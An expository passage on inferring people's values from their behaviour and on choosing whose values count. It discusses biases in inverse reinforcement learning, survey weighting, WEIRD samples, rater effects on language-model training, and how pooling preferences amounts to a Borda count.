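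Asking ordinary people to decide is fairer, but they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even people's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. This is a reason to ask each person more than once, and perhaps to draw on general theories of human nature, but it doesn't justify letting the model's builder decide alone.

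### False beliefs and systematic biases

A model is misspecified if it cannot represent the process that produced the data. In IRL, the misspecified part is often the model of how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this leads to wrong conclusions about what people want.

One reason the same behaviour can fit different values is that people act on false beliefs. Someone walks to a café, finds it closed and walks home. If a model assumes that she knew it was closed, it will attribute the trip to something else, such as a love of walking. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. *Data for IRL*, a forum post summarising a summer research project, describes a person who takes a long route because she doesn't know about a short cut.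 A model that assumes she knows about it will infer that something along the long route attracts her.

Observers can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If their model includes an action the person cannot take, the person will seem to prefer not to take it. A resident who cannot open the heavy door to the garden would seem to dislike being outdoors.

Systematic biases are harder to deal with than random mistakes, because random mistakes tend to average out over many observations, while a bias pushes every observation in the same direction. Steinhardt and Evans show this with a simulated writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last one. A fully rational person would either write it on the first day, since finishing early is slightly better, or decide that it wasn't worth writing. They analysed her behaviour with a model that allowed for random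 mistakes but not for procrastination. After she had waited six days, the model implied with high confidence that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate of how much she cared rose only to about its level before any observations, because the model treated the whole sequence as very erratic behaviour.

Their second model allowed that she might give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Both models were fitted to the same behaviour, and the second did better because it included the right bias. But someone had to think of that bias in advance, and people have many others.

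It can be unclear whether a behaviour reflects a bias. *Data for IRL* treats a person who chooses a safer option with a lower average payoff as irrational, and warns that a model may mistake this caution for a preference. But economists usually regard caution about risk as a legitimate taste. If they are right, the model is correct to treat it as a preference. The person's choices can't settle which view is right, so the disagreement is about a normative assumption.

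### Watching for too short a time

A short record of behaviour can be misleading even if the model of the chooser is right. *Data for IRL* gives a small example in which someone has taken the first few steps of a route. Those steps are part of the best path to each of six destinations, so the record cannot show which one the person is heading for.

A longer record of behaviour doesn't always solve the problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring it below 99%. If researchers pick whichever model predicts best, they may pick the one that is completely wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving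 more weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goals, such as the one for day 100, but researchers would first have to identify those predictions.

The available data also tend to be of the wrong kind, because researchers can more easily get brief records of many people than long records of a few. Suppose a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points between two polls of different voters. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by observing the same voters repeatedly. Internet companies have long records of individuals, but mostly of what they do online. Their records might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for.

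### People who are still learning

A person may not yet know what she likes. A new resident might try everything on the menu for several weeks before settling on the soup, and an observer who assumes every early choice was a considered one will misread her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn in this situation, where the person finds out how rewarding each choice is but the observer sees only the choices.

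They first assume only that, as the person learns, her average regret per meal shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total amount by which her meals fall short of having the best dish every time. If each meal is worth between 0 and 1, and her total regret after T meals is at most √T, then after 100 meals it is at most 10, an average of 0.1 per meal. An observer can do nearly as well by simply guessing that the last dish she chose is her favourite. Serving her dishes by that rule would lead to a total regret of at most 1 + 10 = 11 over the same 100 meals.

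An observer who watches a person choose her meals can work out what to serve her, but not how much she likes the other dishes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a person who chooses the same dish every time. She may like it far more than the others, or she may like them all equally, and in both cases her regret is zero because no other dish would have been better for her. Her choices are the same in both cases, so no method can tell them apart, and the error in estimating her full preferences doesn't shrink however long the observer watches. This matters when her usual dish runs out and the observer has to choose another.

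The observer can learn her preferences better if she sometimes chooses dishes she likes less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assume that she chooses according to the logit formula, using her current estimates of how good each dish is, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often she chooses each dish and inverts the formula to estimate the rewards. If her own total error grows no faster than √T, the guaranteed limit on the observer's average error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. A hundred times as many meals would then reduce that limit by a factor of somewhat less than ten. The guarantee applies only after she has tried every dish, and it is weak if there is a dish she hardly ever chooses.

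The observer still has to know how consistently the person chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the logit formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and they leave open whether an observer can recover the person's choice probabilities equally well. Their results are mathematical, so they show what would be possible with people who learn in these ways, but not how many people do.

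### Wanting without liking

Even someone with true beliefs and long experience may want things she doesn't enjoy. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites research showing that wanting and liking involve distinct brain processes. Some interventions suppress wanting and leave liking unchanged, while others do the reverse. Choices may therefore show what a person wants without showing what she enjoys.

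Sotala discusses a test in which children point to one of two trays, one with two treats and one with five, knowing that they will get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and end up with two, even though they understand the rule. On a simple revealed-preference analysis, they prefer fewer treats. It is much more likely that they want more treats but cannot stop themselves from pointing at the larger number.

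A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. If he takes it, his behaviour shows which desire was stronger at that moment, but not which one he would endorse. Sotala suggests that machines learning human values should focus on what people like, since wanting without liking often resembles an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

The suggestion fits theories on which welfare consists in pleasant experiences. But a parent who gets up at night for a crying baby may not enjoy it at all, and few would call it a compulsion. The addict may enjoy the drug as well as want it, in which case focusing on liking would favour the desire he wishes he didn't have. Observers would also need evidence other than choices, such as facial expressions or reports of how something felt, and that evidence can mislead too.

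### How the way of measuring changes the answer

Estimates of impatience show how much a result can depend on the method. Economists express impatience as a discount rate, which is 20% a year for someone who finds £100 now and £120 in a year equally attractive. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a paper on machines that would follow society's values, discusses a review of 41 studies that estimated discount rates from either behaviour or survey answers. The estimates ran from −6% to infinity. A rate of −6% means that people would accept £94 in a year instead of £100 now, while an infinite rate means that no later sum would make up for the wait.

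Baum thinks much of the variation comes from how the researchers measured patience, although people do differ in patience and some of the studies concerned health rather than money. A 1995 experiment in the Netherlands shows how sensitive the answers can be. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. They offered a second group a 50% chance of each amount at the same times, and only 39% chose the earlier date. Halving both chances should make no difference to someone who simply applies a fixed discount rate. One possible explanation is that people in the first group liked the certainty of money in hand and did not fully trust a promise to pay them later.

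The first group's choices would still look like extreme impatience. On the usual calculation, anyone who turns down an extra 10% for waiting a month has a discount rate above 200% a year. That calculation leaves out distrust, inflation and the chance to invest the money. Someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may simply expect to invest the $100 and have more than $200 by then.

It also matters whether people are gaining or losing money. According to *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, almost everyone would rather receive $5 today than in a year, but when people have to lose $5, some prefer to lose it today and others prefer to lose it later. Researchers also disagree on the formula for turning such choices into a discount rate. *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models* (Doyle, 2013) covers more than twenty. Researchers who report one discount rate for a person have therefore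 already chosen answers to several disputed questions.

Baum argues that a machine's designers must decide how it will measure values, because it can't learn any values until it has a way of measuring them. His example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would go fast, but one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. Both methods are technically easy, and a designer could argue that either one finds what she really values.

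### When choices and reasons conflict

One response is to record people's reasons along with their choices, and to decide beforehand what to do if the two conflict. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, tried this with data from 1,376 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and could explain each choice in writing. Four annotators marked the values that the explanations mentioned, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

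To rank the values from choices alone, the researchers listed the values relevant to each option and gave each one the points that the participant had given the option. They then used the participants' explanations to correct the ranking. If a participant explained an option by mentioning one value but not another that ranked higher, the researchers assumed that the second value had played no part in that choice and removed its points. They also used the explanations to break ties.

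Suppose a participant gives 60 points to letting residents organise their own energy, because she values self-determination, and 40 to the market, because she values cost-effectiveness. The first option is relevant to all five values, but the second only to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation. Based on her choices alone, these three values tie for first place with 100 points each, while nature and self-determination have 60. Correcting for her explanation of the first option takes 60 points from each of the three. Self-determination and nature now have the most points, with 60 each, and self-determination ranks first because she mentioned it. This ranking is more plausible, except that nature comes second even though she never mentioned it. Nature kept its points because the correction only lowers values that ranked above the one she gave as her reason.

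Siebert and colleagues base their method on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. This is a normative assumption, because it gives people's words priority over their choices. It would favour the environmentalist's opinions about driving over her driving. It is also open to doubt, because the men who explained why they had chosen a photograph were giving reasons too, even though they had rejected that photograph.

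To test the method, Siebert and colleagues asked two people to read participants' choices and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the two evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 3.31 times as well as the choice-only method. But the choice-only method was easy to beat. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so that method ranked it first, or joint first, for every participant, whatever they had chosen. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which favoured any method that used them. A ranking based only on the explanations did well too, so it is unclear how much the choices contributed.

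The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged. These were difficult cases, because Siebert and colleagues had selected pairs of values that their methods ranked differently. Still, two informed people who saw the same choices and written reasons disagreed more often than not about what a participant valued. Nobody had asked the participants whether the rankings were right, so Siebert and colleagues could not check the evaluators or the methods against the participants' own views. They suggest asking participants in future.

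## Who has to be observed for the result to speak for people in general?

Even if researchers could read each participant's values perfectly, they would still have to decide who has standing, meaning whose values count. Having standing is different from taking part. An opinion poll of 1,000 adults may represent millions of people who were not asked, and researchers can observe someone closely but then leave that person's values out.

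### Whose values count

Baum argues that anyone who builds a machine to follow society's values must decide whose values count (standing) before the machine starts to learn. The designers can't leave that decision to the people the machine observes, because somebody has to choose those people first. Similarly, American women gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them. The argument also applies to human researchers who learn about values by observing people.

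Designers decide who has standing, meaning whose values count, even if they never think about it. If a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its occupants, only the occupants have standing. They gain from speed, while people outside the car get more of the pollution than of the benefit. The stakes are not trivial, since Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed to drive.

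There are two different reasons to give many people standing. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so leaving them out wrongs them whatever the result. The other is that many people's values, taken together, are likely to be better than one person's. As Baum points out, this second reason needs a standard of "better", and taking that standard from the same people would make the argument circular.

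Children are a hard case on either view. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and they are denied the vote on the ground that they cannot yet make reasoned judgements. Baum thinks that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But parents who want their children to do well may not share their values. Baum also notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so leaving them out would shift the result.

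Some people have values that most of us would not want a machine to adopt. Baum's examples include serial killers, who might teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously. Some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, and designers could similarly exclude antisocial people. They would then need a definition of "antisocial", and Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to show how much such definitions have changed. Designers could instead include these people and discard only their preferences for harming others. A violent prisoner also has preferences about food, company and privacy, and these may be as informative as anyone else's.

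Future generations cannot take part. People alive today tend to give future events less weight than present ones, so a method that learns only from them will probably neglect their descendants. Baum therefore wants designers to decide from the start whether future people have standing. If they do, someone alive now has to guess their values, and nobody can check the guess by sampling them. There may also be so many of them that counting each one equally would leave the present generation with almost no say.

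### Three aims for a sample

A representative sample is a group of participants from whom we can draw conclusions about a stated population. Even after researchers decide whose values count, they may want the sample to match the proportions of different groups in the population, to cover every viewpoint, or to give more weight to the people most affected.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a care home with 50 residents, and the owner of the pub next door wants to keep it open later. The council wants to know how people weigh quiet against a livelier evening. In fact, 10% of the care home's residents and 70% of everyone else favour the later hours.

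To match population shares, the council can draw 200 people at random. On average the sample will contain one care-home resident, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The expected share in favour of the later hours is 69.7%, which matches the town as a whole. But the council may never learn why the care-home residents object.

To cover every viewpoint, the council might recruit 20 people each from the care home, the pub's staff, its customers and the neighbouring streets. It would then hear most of the reasons on both sides. But the sample would no longer match the town's population, so the share of the sample that favours the later hours would be a poor estimate of support across the town.

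The council might also decide that the residents should count for more, because the noise will be outside their windows. If it gives them half the total weight, support for the later hours falls to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. The weighted majority now opposes the later hours, even though nobody's values have changed.

Choosing the weights is an ethical decision, and observing behaviour does little to settle it. Baum quotes a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. To apply that rule, we would have to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which a model of choice cannot do without further assumptions. Counting everyone equally is simpler, but it lets a majority override a minority every time. The United States gives each state two senators regardless of population, to protect the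 small states.

Researchers can also give some people more weight than others by accident. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a small group who talked to it a great deal taught it obscenities. Whenever someone pools observations without regard to who produced them, the people observed most have the most influence. In a care home, a resident whom staff observe on 200 evenings would count ten times as much as one observed on 20.

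### How unusual are psychology's usual participants?

Most psychological research has used samples that represent humanity as a whole very poorly. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of the people studied, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues call such people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

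Henrich and colleagues argue that many traits vary between societies and that Americans are often far from the middle of the human range, so a narrow sample can misrepresent people in general. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s researchers measured the illusion in 16 societies by adjusting the lines until they looked equal to each participant. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other, the largest difference of any group, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among squared-off walls and corners.

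Evidence from economic games bears more directly on values, because researchers use people's choices in them to measure fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of real money with a stranger. If the stranger refuses the offer, neither gets anything. In industrialised countries, proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and strangers often refuse offers below about 30%. By the 1990s, some researchers took this pattern as evidence of a sense of fairness that had evolved in all humans.

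Anthropologists and economists then took such games to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and others accepted them. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. Among the 15 societies in the project's later round, American adults gave the most on average, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where they belonged to a world religion. Henrich and colleagues conclude that the games may measure local norms for dealing with money and strangers, rather than a universal taste for equal shares.

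The review covers traits that psychologists had assumed to be universal, and leaves out personal values because psychologists already expected those to vary. Many of the traits it covers belong to the planner rather than the reward function. For example, Henrich and colleagues cite research in which the Tsimane discounted the future ten times as steeply as WEIRD participants. If a Tsimane farmer passed up a larger but later reward, an observer who assumed American levels of patience would think the farmer didn't want it much. Assumptions based on studies of students can therefore distort our estimates of other people's values, even when we observe those people directly.

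*We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a response on the anthropology blog Neuroanthropology, distinguishes the review's claim that behavioural science rests on a narrow sample from its claim, which the post calls more controversial, that WEIRD people are often outliers. The participant counts are enough to establish the first claim, but the second depends on experiments that work the same way everywhere.

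Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but doubt that economic games reveal deep psychological differences between societies. They suggest that players in different societies may instead interpret the game differently. For instance, one person might see the money as a windfall to share and another as payment for taking part, so they could make different offers while having the same view of fairness. This is the familiar problem of inferring what people want without knowing what they believe, although a difference in how people interpret a situation can itself be cultural.

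Henrich and colleagues concede that people everywhere probably share a great deal, and that comparing only two societies can't show which one is unusual. On the measures from the games, the Tsimane are about as unusual as Americans, but at the opposite end of the range. The evidence is strong enough that we shouldn't assume findings about Americans apply to everyone. It is less clear that Americans are unusual in general, because few traits have been compared across many societies.

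The part of WEIRD we attend to also matters. Researchers often treat the term as a synonym for "Western" and, because East Asians are easy to recruit, use them as the contrast. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues question this habit in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025). They gave 47 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls national samples around the world, to an older language model (a text-generating program like those behind chatbots). They compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories.

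The model's answers were closest to those of people in rich and Western places. When Qi and colleagues considered all five WEIRD characteristics together, wealth best predicted how closely the answers matched, and education, industry and democracy added nothing detectable. East Asia and Russia were fairly well represented. The result concerns one model and the text it learned from, so it doesn't show that wealth shapes people's values. But it suggests that the largest gap in the evidence is among poorer people, and that adding participants from Tokyo or Seoul wouldn't fill it.

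### Correcting a lopsided sample by weighting

Researchers often have too few participants from some group and try to correct for this afterwards by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. In a properly drawn survey, as Haziza and Beaumont explain in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, each person's starting weight is one divided by their chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 500 chance stands for 500 people. Volunteers have no known chance of selection, so researchers usually compare the sample with a census instead.

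Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and group B the other 20%, but 950 of 1,000 participants come from A and only 50 from B. In the population, 30% of A and 70% of B hold some value, and the participants are typical of their groups. The unweighted estimate is

(950 × 30% + 50 × 70%) / 1,000 = 32%

Each member of A should have a weight of 80/95 = 0.842, and each member of B a weight of 20/5 = 4. The weighted estimate is then

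0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

which is the correct figure for the population.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because much of the result now depends on 50 people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which Healthcare Economist sets out, gives the size of the equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

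The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 950 × 0.842² + 50 × 4² = 1,473.7, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,473.7, or about 679. The margin of error grows from about 3.0 percentage points to 3.7. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish derived the measure for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, as they do here.

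Weighting also adds no information about B. With 50 participants from B, the estimated share of people in B who hold the value has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The table compares three ways of choosing 1,000 participants.

| Participants from A and B | Effective sample for the whole population | Margin of error for B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 679 | ±13 points |
| 800 and 200 | 1,000 | ±6 points |
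| 500 and 500 | 735 | ±4 points |

Recruiting groups in proportion to their share of the population is best for estimating the overall figure, but recruiting equal numbers from each group provides more information about the minority. Researchers who want both have to recruit more people.

A more serious problem arises if the members of B who take part are not typical of B. For example, B might be people who live in institutions, and only the healthiest might join the study. Suppose that 50% of the participants from B hold the value, although 70% of B as a whole do. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%, which is better than the unweighted 31% but still 4 percentage points too low. Researchers could not detect this error from the data, and recruiting more of the same kind of people would not reduce it. Such errors are likely when the people who refuse to take part differ from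 those who agree.

The groups also have to be relevant to the value being studied. The statisticians Little and Vartivarian conclude that weighting variables should above all predict the survey's outcome, and only secondarily predict who responds. If 30% of A and 30% of B held the value, weighting would leave the estimate at about 30% but still cut the effective sample to 679. Researchers who weight by age and sex when the value depends on religion would lose precision and might correct very little.

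Weighting could not make the samples that Henrich and colleagues describe representative of people in general. Of 1,000 participants in such samples, about 960 would come from countries with 12% of the world's population and 40 from everywhere else. If we weighted those 40 people to stand for the other 88%, the effective sample size would be about 52. Those 40 would also have to be typical of most of Asia, Africa and Latin America, which is very unlikely.

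### Recruiting for difference

The alternative is to recruit a varied group from the start. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a study of what people want from language models, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants described their values in their own words and rated how important they found various qualities in a model, such as being factual or reflecting their values. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies on a sliding scale.

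Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American participants to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, aiming for at least 300 people in each country. Elsewhere they set up 33 national studies and gave each region of the world a similar quota, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The British and American samples can support estimates about those countries, though both still differed somewhat from the census. The rest of the dataset offers a range of viewpoints. An average over all 1,500 people would not describe any actual population, because around two-fifths of them come from Britain and the United States.

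Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. All of them spoke English, used the internet and were over 18. Although the study covered many countries, it therefore did not reach most of the people in them, and it could not include anyone who can't read a screen or type a reply.

PRISM records ratings and stated preferences rather than ordinary behaviour. Kirk and colleagues do not call the ratings "revealed preferences" because they do not want to misuse the economists' term. The qualities participants first said mattered to them were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues think the topic, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this.

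Kirk and colleagues used the dataset to test directly whether it matters who takes part. They drew many small panels from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how other groups had rated that model. They call these ratings welfare, although how much someone likes a chatbot's replies is a much narrower measure than how well their life goes. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than panels of 100 drawn from everybody.

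Panels of 100 white Americans made better choices than mixed panels of the same size, judged by average ratings across the whole population, but their choices were worse for people who were not white. Perhaps this is because a more uniform panel makes steadier choices and most Americans are white. A sample can raise the population's average while making a minority worse off, so the average alone can't show whether a sample has served everyone.

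No choice of panel would have satisfied most people. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown with three others picked at random, and its chance could only be lower against all 20 others. Even a perfectly representative sample could only reveal this disagreement.

### How the raters change the machine

Developers often train a language model further on people's ratings, so that it produces more of what the raters like. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the raters' identity affects the result in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

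People who saw the same reply gave different ratings about 85% of the time. With other characteristics held constant, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Percentages from this type of statistical model normally describe odds, so they don't mean that men's scores were 18% lower.

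Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and found that the choice of raters modestly changed the models' behaviour. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on white rather than Black participants' ratings.

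A person's group was a poor guide to their ratings. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A man and a woman may well agree more than two women do. Recruiting by sex, politics and ethnicity therefore captures some of the variety in people's judgements but misses much of it, as do models of group difference.

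How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than who supplied them. When they kept every rating, including those that conflicted, training reduced toxicity by 24 points. Replacing each reply's ratings with the majority view reduced it by 16 points, and keeping only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the difference may instead be because discarding disagreements leaves far fewer ratings to learn from.

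The study measured success by having another language model score the trained models' replies, and this model agreed with human experts 85% of the time. When Ali and colleagues say that including more views makes models safer, they mean safer by that model's standard of toxicity. Baum's objection to the wisdom of crowds applies here, because the standard did not come from the 1,095 participants, who disagreed about what was toxic. The participants also came from only two countries, both WEIRD, and included too few conservatives and older people.

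### When representative values conflict with rights

A representative sample of people will include values that many of us reject. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked five older language models questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely the answers resembled those of people in WEIRD countries. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

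BLOOM and Qwen, both trained on text in several languages, gave the answers least like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. BLOOM's answers also violated human rights most often, at 15.6%, while GPT-4's did so least often, at 11.9%. For example, BLOOM agreed with the statement that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". Zhou and colleagues warn that making models more culturally representative may make them more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs.

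With only five models, the pattern is weak. Llama-3 was nearly as WEIRD as GPT-4 but had the second-highest rate of violations, at 14.7%, and it too agreed with the statement about fathers. Qwen and GPT-3.5 had almost the same rate, 14.0% and 13.9%, although GPT-3.5 was much more WEIRD. When the judges used a human rights declaration from South-East Asia, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, above both BLOOM and Qwen.

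Some of the supposed violations were not value judgements. The judges marked a model down for answering that opposition candidates in the country's elections are "fairly often" prevented from running, but someone who gives that answer may be reporting a fact they deplore. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 of the judges' verdicts by hand and found 91% of them correct, but their two checkers had disagreed about 12% of the cases. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is only a personal preference.

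Learning the majority's values can conflict with protecting people's rights, whether or not a language model is involved. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. A method that faithfully learned the majority view in Tajikistan would learn that wife-beating is sometimes justified, even though the wives have standing too. Giving more weight to the people most affected might change the result, but not if many of the women also accept the practice. Zhou and colleagues suggest also training models on written human rights principles. Designers would then have to choose the principles, which would override some of a representative sample's views.

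## How can differences between people be kept in the model?

Recruiting varied participants achieves little if the model then gives them all the same values. A researcher can fit one reward function to everybody, a separate one to each person, or one to each group. The researcher may choose groups such as men and women in advance, or look for clusters of people who behave alike. A fourth option, a hierarchical model, gives each person separate values but assumes that they come from a shared distribution, so data on other people helps us estimate the values of someone we have hardly observed.

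### One reward function for everybody

Suppose that for half the residents of a care home, eating supper near the television is worth 2 more than eating elsewhere, and for the other half it is worth 2 less. By the logit formula, with c set to 1, residents in the first group sit near the television 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 88% of the time, and those in the second group do so 12% of the time. If the observer records the same number of suppers from each group, the pooled share is 50%, and the pooled estimate of the difference in value is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. That estimate would mean that residents don't care whether they sit near the television, when in fact all of them do.

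The pooled model still predicts the overall share perfectly, so checking only that share would reveal nothing wrong. But the model fails to predict what a particular resident will do. Observing more suppers doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0 more precise.

A pooled estimate generally isn't the average of people's preferences. If sitting near the television is worth 4 to one resident and 0 to another, the first sits there 98% of the time and the second 50%. The pooled share is 74%, which gives an estimate of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, about half the true average of 2. Once someone nearly always picks an option, liking it even more hardly changes their behaviour, so pooling undercounts strong preferences.

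### Pooling as a way of settling disagreement

Researchers who pool everyone's choices have already chosen a way to settle disagreements, though they may think they have left that question for later. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting a single logit-type model to comparisons from people with different preferences ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The result holds if the data include every pair of options equally often.

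For example, suppose a home with 50 residents is choosing what to put on every Sunday afternoon. Thirty residents prefer music to cards and cards to a film. The other 20 prefer cards to a film and a film to music. The points are

music: 30 × 2 + 20 × 0 = 60

cards: 30 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 70

film: 30 × 0 + 20 × 1 = 20

Cards wins, although 30 of the 50 residents prefer music to cards. This result has some merit, because cards is nobody's last choice. But music would have won by 30 to 20 if the observer had never recorded any choices involving films, so the home's Sunday activity depends on which options the observer chose to study.

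The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Suppose nine residents slightly like having the television on, at +0.5 each, and the tenth can't bear it, at −10. The nine choose to have it on 62% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so the pooled share is 56% and the estimate favours the television. But the average of the ten values is −0.55, which is against it. *Distributional Preference Learning* calls averaging a natural and often desirable way to combine people's utilities. However, averaging requires comparing strength of feeling between people, which is a familiar problem. We may have good reasons to reject both rules.

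In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from moral aggregation, which weighs different values or moral considerations against each other. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote on standing.) They argue that designers who combine people's preferences to avoid taking a moral position only move the moral decision elsewhere, "often opaquely". In the Sunday example, the decision is hidden in the model-fitting step.

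If the observer instead estimates each resident's preferences separately, the home can try several rules on the same estimates and see who loses under each. Someone then has to choose a rule openly, though the comparison doesn't show which one is right.

### One reward function for each person

The obvious way to keep differences between people is to fit a separate model to each person, but we seldom have enough observations of each one. For the resident in the earlier example, 20 suppers gave an estimated noise effect of 2.23 on the log-odds of eating alone, with a standard error of 1.05.

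With estimates this rough, people who respond to noise in the same way can look different. Suppose noise has an effect of exactly 0.8 on each of 50 residents, and the observer watches each of them for 20 evenings. With a standard error of about 1.05, roughly 11 of the 50 would get a negative estimate, as though noise made them seek company. The observer might report these 11 as a distinct group who enjoy a lively room, when their behaviour on those evenings was unusual only by chance.

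Small records can also produce absurd estimates. If a resident ate alone on all 10 noisy evenings, the log-odds would be ln(10/0), which is infinite. And modelling each person separately gives no predictions for a new resident, although the staff would use what they knew about the others.

### Groups chosen in advance: the cooking game

Fitting one reward function to each group gives the model more data. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn how altruistic each group was by watching its members play a game, much as a child picks up the customs of a community.

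The game was a version of Overcooked, in which players run a kitchen. A player puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points, as often as possible in 60 seconds. Each participant played next to a second cook, without knowing that it was a computer program. The second cook had to walk much further for onions, and called for help whenever it was carrying nothing as it passed a bridge between the kitchens. The participant could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time away from making soup.

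In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, where half met a cook who helped and half met one who didn't. In the third round, back in the easier kitchen, those who had been helped shared clearly more than before. Those who had not been helped shared about as much as in the first round.

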